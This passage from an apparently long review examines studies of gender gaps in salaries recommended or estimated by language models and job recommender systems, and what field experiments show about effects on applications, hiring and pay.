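Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average preference to someone who has stated none is statistical discrimination, even if the models correctly predict what most women and men want. Zhang and Kuhn described the same dilemma for job boards. Their solution, asking people what they want, should be easier for a chatbot, which can ask the user before it answers.

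Tests with identical prompts also miss differences in how women and men ask for advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied investment advice from GPT-5.2. They found that two-thirds of the gender difference in the recommended share of equities arose because women and men wrote different prompts, and one-third came from gender labels on otherwise identical prompts. If salary advice works the same way, swapping names captures less than half of the difference that users experience. The rest is harder to judge, because differences in prompts may reflect real differences in what people need.

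The experiments by Born and colleagues covered only US jobs, English prompts and, in the second experiment, stereotypically White names. They also can't show whether the gap comes from the original training text, later training or the way a model generates its answers.

### Estimating pay from a résumé

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues studied the employer's side in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026). They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one female and one male for each of six racial or ethnic groups. All 12 listed the same jobs, qualifications and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior HR expert.

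When the researchers told the models to use the entire profile, the average estimate was higher for the male version in every combination of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or $756 to $2,715. In another test, they told the models to base the salary only on the name, even though the prompt still included the full résumé.

| Model | Recruiter, name only | Recruiter, entire profile | Senior expert, name only | Senior expert, entire profile |
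|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek | 4.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Mistral | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Instructing the models to focus on the name widened the gap in eight of the ten cases; the exceptions were Llama's results for both roles. Keita and colleagues treat this as a stress test because an instruction to set a salary from a name may itself lead the model to use gender.

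The résumés differed in wording as well as gender. The female versions used words such as "understanding" and "people manager", and the male versions "technical" and "technical lead". A recruiter could reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager, whatever their gender. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on 300 résumés that combined each type of name with each type of wording. In the table, "Name" includes the title and pronouns, and positive figures mean that the male name or the male wording raised the estimate.

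| Model | Recruiter, name | Recruiter, wording | Senior expert, name | Senior expert, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | −0.19% (not significant) | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45% (not significant) | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47% (not significant) | 2.85% |

The wording mattered in all eight cases, while the name had a significant effect in only four. The range of 0.98 to 2.82 per cent therefore overstates the effect of gender alone for at least some models. For GPT-4o-mini, there is no sign that a male name raised the estimate.

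Keita and colleagues also asked for ten suitable job titles. For GPT-4o-mini, the male and female versions shared about 2.7 of their top five titles on average, but a model can also give different lists for identical prompts. Male versions got slightly more managerial titles. The researchers compared the titles and kinds of work but not the pay of the suggested jobs, so the study doesn't give a recommended-wage gap.

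In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo reported a contrast between hiring and pay similar to the one Nghiem and colleagues had found. They asked seven models to act as a hiring manager and assess 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. Across all models, women were 14 per cent more likely than men to get the job, and most models also rated women as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average.

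The largest gap was 11 cents on the dollar, in Mistral's recommendations for consulting jobs. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. These results come from a 2024 master's thesis that tested models now several generations old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

### Matching candidates to jobs

A model can offer men and women equal pay for each job and still produce a wage gap by choosing men for the better-paid jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, measured this gap using 332,044 real job ads from an Indian government portal. For each ad, they asked a model which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". Using the 36 per cent of ads that stated a salary, they compared the advertised pay of jobs for which the model chose the woman with that of jobs for which it chose the man.

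The share of ads for which the models chose the woman ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma. To compare the models fairly, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for half of the ads. Most models still chose women for lower-paid jobs. The gap ranged from 9 log points for Llama 3.1, where women's jobs paid about 9 per cent less than men's, to 84 log points for Ministral, where they paid about 57 per cent less. Llama 3 instead chose women for jobs that paid about 16 per cent more.

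These gaps are much larger than the 1 to 3 per cent in the résumé studies, partly because the model had to choose between the candidates. Suppose it gives the woman a probability of 0.49 for every job with above-average pay and 0.51 for every other job. It barely distinguishes between the candidates, yet it picks the man for all the better-paid jobs and the woman for all the rest. The threshold adjustment can also turn small differences into a large gap, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities and not on how far apart they are. The gap therefore shows what would happen if an employer followed the model's choices, but not how strongly the model favours either candidate.

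van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, whose study first appeared in October 2025, found almost no salary gap within occupations. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 US occupations, with a name, gender, salary and short biography. The median gap across occupations was zero in three models and $750 in Gemini. The corresponding gap in US labour statistics was $7,592 in men's favour.

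In this study, the models chose the workers' genders themselves, and often made every worker in an occupation the same gender. DeepSeek and Mistral did this for half or more of the occupations. Comparing salaries within an occupation required both men and women, as well as official data, which left between 11 and 24 occupations per model. Even if the gap within these occupations were zero, there could still be a raw gap across all the invented workers, because the models could have put more men in well-paid occupations.

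### Task, detail and choice of average

The choice between mean and median explains part of the disagreement. If a model often repeats the same round figure, a change in a minority of its answers can move the mean without moving the median. Suppose it recommends $90,000 to 60 men and $95,000 to 40, but $90,000 to 80 women and $95,000 to 20. Both medians are $90,000, but the mean is $92,000 for men and $91,000 for women. Nghiem and colleagues' results fit this pattern, and the study of invented workers could have missed mean gaps of about 1 per cent for the same reason.

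In the résumé study, at least, a few extreme answers did not cause the small gaps. When Keita and colleagues removed the highest and lowest values, the gap remained significant for every model and role. The choice of average also cannot easily explain Claude's gap of nearly $16,000, because a mean gap that large requires either many answers that differ or a few that differ enormously.

Measured bias also depends on the task. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave several models different tasks while varying a stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status. When the models took on these identities themselves and answered multiple-choice test questions, only five of 720 comparisons between groups were significant, fewer than the 36 expected by chance. When users with these identities asked what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant,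 compared with the 20 expected by chance. Only 40 of those 400 compared women with men, so the total is weak evidence about gender alone. Test questions also have correct answers, so identity has less room to affect the response than it does in salary advice.

The studies by Nghiem and Gerszberg and their colleagues show that language models can favour one gender in hiring tasks and another in salary tasks. Based on a review of earlier audits, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) likewise suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

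The task may also help explain the results for invented workers. A model asked for a typical software developer is describing an occupation, so it can give the usual salary regardless of gender. Negotiation advice is for one person, and the model may use any details it has about that person. Gemini 2.5 had a median gap of $750 in the first task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a mean gap of at least $1,594 in the second. But the two studies also differed in the occupations, the model version and the type of average.

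The evidence on whether more detail about a candidate reduces the gap is mixed. Nghiem and colleagues expected a biography to reduce it by giving the model something other than a name to use. Among occupations with a significant gap, the average gap was smaller with biographies, at 1.17 per cent instead of 3.75 for Llama 3 and 0.73 instead of 1.13 for GPT-3.5. But there were 20 times as many answers with biographies, which meant that much smaller gaps could reach significance and lower the average.

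The averages for the 16 occupations with official pay data avoid this problem because they include gaps of any size. Adding a biography to the prompt raised the average gap from 0.42 to 1.01 per cent for Llama 3 and from 0.14 to 0.40 per cent for GPT-3.5. Random variation can't easily explain the rise, since it would inflate the gaps more in the smaller sample, which had no biographies. So more detail doesn't reliably stop gender from affecting a model's answers.

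None of these three explanations accounts for the differences between models in the same experiment. In the study by Born and colleagues, Claude's gap was ten times Llama's, although the task, the information and the type of average were the same. GPT-4 gave consistent results in two quite different studies. It did not offer women less in the hiring-manager experiment, and its median gap was zero for invented workers. A better test would give the same models all of these tasks, with and without a biography, and report means and medians.

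### Instructions to be fair

Users who can't retrain a commercial chatbot can still ask it to be fair. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested whether such requests work, using job and news recommendations from three small open models in March 2026. For jobs, they gave each model ten items from the history of each of 300 CareerBuilder users and asked for five job titles. The prompt referred to "this user" or replaced those words with "her", "him", "them" or a role such as "a senior citizen".

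They compared an ordinary prompt with three that mentioned fairness. One described the model as an unbiased recommender, another told it to reflect on possible biases, and the third named the characteristic to ignore, such as gender. To measure unfairness, they calculated how similar each group's recommendations were to those for the neutral "this user". The score was the difference between the most and least similar groups, with lower scores counting as fairer. For example, average similarities of 0.66 for "him", 0.62 for "them" and 0.60 for "her" would give a score of 0.06.

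The paper's headline is that fairness improved by up to 74 per cent. That figure is for age, from Llama with the instruction to reflect on bias, and uses the standard deviation across groups instead of the range. For gender in job recommendations, most of the fairness prompts made the scores worse:

| Gender score for jobs, by overlap of titles | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
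| Unbiased role | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Reflect on bias | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Name the characteristic | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 |

Across the paper's four similarity measures, the fairness prompts scored worse than the ordinary prompt in 29 of 36 comparisons. All seven improvements came from prompts that named the characteristic, and each lowered the score by about a quarter or more.

The 74 per cent improvement may also have made the recommendations less relevant. Rotar and colleagues compared the suggested titles with later items in each user's history, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. They describe relevance as comparable, but their text and table differ on which prompt reduced it most for Llama. For the four age-related roles, the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.29 if the table's labels are correct, or to 0.37 if the text is correct.

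Rotar and colleagues did not measure pay, and their fairness score could miss a wage gap. Suppose the "her" version of a list replaces two of the five jobs on the neutral list with worse-paid ones, and the "his" version replaces two with better-paid ones. Both versions still share three jobs with the neutral list, so the score is zero, the fairest possible result.

Gerszberg and colleagues tested the effect of prompts on pay by asking the models to explain their decisions, to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, or to do both. These prompts worked better for pay than for hiring or ratings of qualifications, but none worked consistently across models. Asking for an explanation also made the models 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone.

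Their measure of bias makes the size of any improvement hard to judge. It is 1 minus the p-value for the difference between two genders, averaged over the pairs of genders. With about 3,000 salary answers per gender for each prompt, even a small gap can have a p-value near zero, so a prompt could halve the pay gap and still leave the bias score at almost 1.

Keita and colleagues also prompted models to act as a senior HR expert who had formal ethics or fairness training and used standardised methods to set salaries. The regular recruiter in their prompts had no training in avoiding bias. The salary gap was smaller with the expert than with the recruiter for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, but larger for Llama and Mistral. The two roles also differed in experience, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness. Every model estimated higher pay for the male versions in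 both roles.

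## From recommended pay to actual pay

The advertised pay for a recommended job becomes income only if the person sees the job, applies, gets it and is paid that amount. Women and men can differ at each step, so the wage gap in their earnings can be larger or smaller than the gap in their recommendations, or absent.

### From a list of jobs to a wage

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men each get ten recommendations for jobs that pay either 12 or 14 euros an hour. Each woman's list has five jobs at 12 euros and five at 14, and each man's has four at 12 and six at 14. The recommended-wage gap is 20 cents an hour.

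The better-paid jobs tend to be lower on the women's lists, so women read 40 per cent of their 12-euro ads but 30 per cent of their 14-euro ads. Men read 35 per cent of both. Women then apply for 20 per cent of the 12-euro jobs they read about and 16 per cent of the 14-euro jobs, perhaps because they expect employers to turn them down. Men apply for 20 per cent of both. Employers accept one application in 20, whatever the applicant's gender.

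| Step | Women, 12 euros | Women, 14 euros | Men, 12 euros | Men, 14 euros | Gap in mean pay (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.20 |
| Read | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 0.34 |
| Applied for | 400 | 240 | 280 | 420 | 0.45 |
| Hired | 20 | 12 | 14 | 21 | 0.45 |

The gap more than doubles, although employers treat everyone equally. Women are also less likely to get a job (32 women do, against 35 men). Among those hired, women earn 3.4 per cent less an hour. Women's average pay from these jobs is 12 per cent lower than men's across all 1,000 people in each group, counting those not hired as zero.

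The same lists could also lead to no gap. If women read 35 per cent of both kinds of ad, then applied to 16 per cent of the 12-euro ads they read and 24 per cent of the 14-euro ads they read, they would send 280 and 420 applications, the same as the men.

### Position in the list

A plain average counts every job on a list equally, but people pay more attention to the top. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, use a simple model of browsing in which the probability that a person sees the job at rank r is

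P(seen) = γ^(r − 1)

Here γ is the probability that someone who has looked at one job goes on to the next. With γ at 0.8, the value in their experiments, everyone sees the first job, 41 per cent see the fifth and 13 per cent see the tenth. Weighting each job's pay by this probability gives a position-weighted average:

weighted pay = Σ γ^(r − 1) × pay at rank r / Σ γ^(r − 1)

If a woman and a man get the same ten jobs, five at 12 euros and five at 14, the plain gap is zero. But if her list starts with the worse-paid jobs and his with the better-paid ones, the weighted averages are 12.49 and 13.51 euros, a gap of about 1 euro. With more patient users (γ = 0.95), the gap is 26 cents. An outside auditor without click data can only guess γ, so the gap is worth reporting for several values.

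An experiment on Sweden's largest job board supports giving more weight to the top of the list. In *How can AI improve search and matching*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) found that recommendations near the top had larger effects on clicks and applications, but the effects on employment did not differ significantly by rank. Users had to press a button to see more than the first few recommendations.

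### Inequalities that group averages miss

Wu and colleagues also propose six measures of unequal exposure, where exposure is the probability that a person sees a job. Each compares actual exposure with a target. The measures differ in whether they look at single users, groups of users or all users together, and at single jobs or groups of jobs. The closest to a recommended-wage gap is the one for groups of users and groups of jobs, called GG-F:

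GG-F = average over all pairs of groups of (mean exposure − mean target exposure)²

Wu and colleagues give an example with two women, two men, two high-paying jobs and two low-paying jobs. All the jobs suit all the candidates, and the system shows one job at a time, so ideally each candidate would see each job a quarter of the time. They describe six systems that miss this target by similar amounts for individuals but have different effects on groups. The table below adds numbers to the example. The jobs pay 14 or 12 euros, and each candidate sees two of them, each half the time.

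| System | What the candidates see | Wage gap (euros) | GG-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone sees one high-paying and one low-paying job, and each gender sees all four jobs between them | 0 | 0 |
| B | One woman and one man see only high-paying jobs; the other two see only low-paying jobs | 0 | 0 |
| C | Both women see the same high-paying and low-paying job; both men see the other two | 0 | 0 |
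| D | Everyone sees the same high-paying and the same low-paying job | 0 | 0 |
| E | Men see only high-paying jobs, and women see only low-paying jobs | 2 | 0.0625 |
| F | Everyone sees only high-paying jobs | 0 | 0.0625 |

The wage gap detects only system E. It misses the inequality between people of the same gender in B, the segregation in C, where women and men never see each other's jobs, and the problem in D, where two employers get no candidates. The Chinese boards were a mild case of C, since the jobs they showed to only one gender differed much more in wording than in pay.

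However, GG-F doesn't replace the wage gap, because it gives E and F the same score even though F treats women and men identically and harms only the employers with low-paying jobs. The measures also require an auditor to decide which jobs suit whom. If a woman asks for part-time work and a man doesn't, the auditor must decide whether they should have the same target, which raises the same dispute as the choice of controls for the conditional gap. Wu and colleagues tested their measures on film ratings, not job recommendations.

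### Effects on applications and hiring

*Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2019) reports an early experiment on automated job-search advice. The researchers invited 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, they offered half of the participants an interface that suggested related occupations, chosen because other workers had made the same move or because the skills were similar. These participants searched more broadly and got 44 per cent more interviews than the control group. The gain went mainly to people who had been searching narrowly. The study found no sign that the interface helped more people find jobs, but it was too small to measure this reliably.

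The Swedish experiment was large enough to detect small effects on employment. Le Barbanchon and colleagues built a recommender based only on users' clicks for Platsbanken, the public employment service's job board. Between April 2021 and March 2022, a random half of 1.9 million users saw personal recommendations, drawn from a random half of 605,000 vacancies. These users applied for the recommended jobs 31 per cent more often, but some of these applications replaced applications for other jobs, and the total did not rise significantly. Among registered job seekers, employment rose by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 60.5 per cent.

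In a study by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, recommending a particular vacancy raised a person's chance of working for that employer by about 10 per cent, from a base of roughly 4 in 10,000. Another abstract of the study gives the increase as 5 per cent. Part of this increase came from people getting one job instead of another. Across all the vacancies the system could have recommended, employment rose by only 2 per cent. The additional applications alone would have raised it by 3.1 per cent, but they were less likely to succeed, which reduced the gain by 1 percentage point. Extra competition for the recommended jobs reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

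Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 800,000 job seekers in France, reported in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*. In November and December 2019, the researchers emailed two-thirds of the job seekers links to firms that were likely to hire, whether or not the firms had advertised a vacancy. A quarter of the recipients clicked on a link. In a survey, recipients reported applying to 7.3 per cent of the recommended firms, compared with an estimated 6.2 per cent had they not received the emails. About one application in 143 led to a job, compared with one in 386 for a typical firm on the service's list of likely recruiters. Over four months, hiring on short-term contracts rose by 1 per cent (p = 0.09), and overall hiring did not change significantly.

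Other French experiments found that changing how people search does not always lead to more jobs. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down*, studied a website that gave job-search tips and suggested occupations and places. Among 212,277 people, it had modest effects on search methods but, according to Behaghel and colleagues, none on employment. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, tested suggestions of related occupations in an experiment with 52,465 job seekers. Among those with accurate or favourable views of their prospects, applications to posted vacancies rose by 11 per cent, but employment did not measurably increase.

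Whether an application succeeds depends partly on how many openings and competitors there are. On Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts, workers save jobs as favourites and get a notification when the employer posts a shift. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) found that recommending the jobs workers were most likely to save sent too many workers to popular jobs with few shifts. In simulations, giving more exposure to jobs with unfilled shifts raised the share of active job seekers who found work in each round from 57.6 to 70.0 per cent. When Timee introduced the new system in one prefecture in early 2026, matches rose relative to a neighbouring prefecture. Because the comparison covered only two prefectures, local events could explain part of the difference.

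The same problem could produce an earnings gap between women and men whose recommended jobs pay the same. If the jobs recommended to women have fewer openings, fewer women will get them. Telling job seekers how much competition they face may help a little. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports field experiments in which showing job seekers which vacancies had few or no applicants raised applications to those vacancies by 0.9 to 6.4 per cent.

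Recommendations to employers can have larger effects. *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations* (Horton, 2017) found that recommending workers to employers in an online labour market increased the fill rate for technical vacancies by 20 per cent. A biased search tool for recruiters could therefore affect hiring even if the recommendations shown to job seekers were fair.

### Effects on pay, and on women and men

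There is much less evidence on pay. Belot and colleagues note that someone still needs to check whether the additional jobs pay as well as others. The hiring records in the French email experiment included the date, type of contract and employer, but not the wage. In Sweden, average monthly earnings rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant effect on wages among people who got a recommended job, and could rule out only effects larger than 5 per cent in either direction.

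That margin is far too wide to detect gaps like those in the audits, such as the 0.2 per cent gap on the Chinese boards. Narrowing it from 5 to 0.2 per cent would take about 625 times as many hires, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the sample were half women and half men, the margin for the difference between the effects on the two groups would be wider still, at about 10 per cent.

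The Swedish figures also suggest that a biased recommender on a site like Platsbanken would have only a small effect on overall pay. Without recommendations, users clicked on 3.77 vacancies a day, of which 0.116, or 3 per cent, were jobs the system would have recommended. Recommendations raised this share to about 4.4 per cent. If each additional recommended job paid women 5 per cent less than the one it replaced, the average pay of all the jobs they clicked on would fall by about 0.07 per cent. The effect could be much larger on a platform like Timee, where workers rely heavily on what the app shows them.

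Neither of the two largest experiments gives strong evidence of different effects on women and men. In Sweden, the effects on clicks, applications, employment and monthly earnings did not differ significantly by gender. Behaghel and colleagues report limited evidence that their emails increased short-term hiring more for women than for men. The Swedish researchers wrote in 2023 that this study had found strong differences by gender, but its 2024 version doesn't support that.

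None of these experiments gave some people an ordinary recommender and others a debiased one, so they don't show whether a smaller recommended-wage gap leads to a smaller gap in earnings. The French audit found that recommendations did not widen the wage gap seen in hires, but it compared simulated recommendations with jobs people had already found. Bied and colleagues designed their later field experiments to compare recommenders, not to measure the effects of using one on a large scale.

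The clearest effect on pay came from a message about wages instead of a list of jobs. Crépon and colleagues used earlier surveys to predict which job seekers were too pessimistic about their prospects. They encouraged these people to search harder and apply for better-paid jobs in the occupations they were already considering, and gave them a benchmark for realistic wages. The lowest wage people would accept rose by 1.9 per cent, mostly among those who had asked for less than the benchmark. Among people whose initial wage demands were low, the share who took a job paying more than their original minimum rose by 5.3 percentage points.

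Women in France tend to ask for less pay than comparable men, so such a message might narrow the wage gap if it reached more women with low demands than men with low demands. But the headline results combine women and men. Crépon and colleagues also cite a German experiment in which information about wages led people to demand higher pay but take longer to find work.

### Advertised pay as data

The Swedish researchers had data on monthly earnings from official registers. Most studies of recommended pay have only the salaries in job ads, which can distort the wage gap in three ways.

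Many job ads state no salary. Over 95 per cent of the ads in Zhang and Kuhn's audit stated one, but only 36 per cent did in the Indian data that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used. Missing salaries distort the measured gap most if they belong to unusually well-paid jobs that one gender sees more often. Suppose a woman's ten recommendations are five jobs at 12 euros and five at 14, and a man's are five at 12, four at 14 and one at 24. The true gap in average pay is 1 euro in his favour. If the employer offering 24 euros leaves the salary out of the ad, the measured gap is 11 cents in her favour.

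When the gap is small, missing salaries could matter even if only 5 per cent of ads lack one. If the Chinese ads without a salary paid 20 per cent more in the jobs unique to men than in those unique to women, the gap across all recommendations would be about 0.3 per cent instead of 0.2. Auditors can check for this problem by reporting the share of ads without a salary separately for women and men.

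Many other ads give a range, which researchers usually reduce to its midpoint. This can change the figure, as it did for Zhang and Kuhn's own profiles. They tried to set each profile's desired wage 20 per cent above its current wage, but some boards accepted only ranges, and the midpoints averaged 26 per cent above the current wage. This error did not bias their comparison, because the woman and man in each pair had the same desired wage.

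Using the midpoints of advertised pay ranges biases the gap if actual pay differs from the midpoint by different amounts, on average, in the jobs shown to women and men. An ad for 8,000 to 14,000 yuan a month and another for 10,000 to 12,000 have the same midpoint, 11,000. If both employers pay new staff a quarter of the way up the range, the first job pays 9,500 yuan and the second 10,500. Calculating the gap from the bottom, middle and top of the ranges would show how much it depends on the point chosen.

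The third problem is that an hourly pay gap leaves out differences in working time, which also affect income. In the French audit, the jobs recommended to women paid about 2.3 per cent less an hour than those recommended to men and had 2.93 fewer hours a week. If the jobs recommended to men averaged 33 hours a week, the gap in weekly pay would be about 11 per cent.

As in Barcelona, the annual salary listed for a part-time job may be the full-time rate, so calculating hourly pay requires knowing how many hours each salary covers. Income differences can then be found by multiplying each job's hourly pay by its hours and comparing the results.
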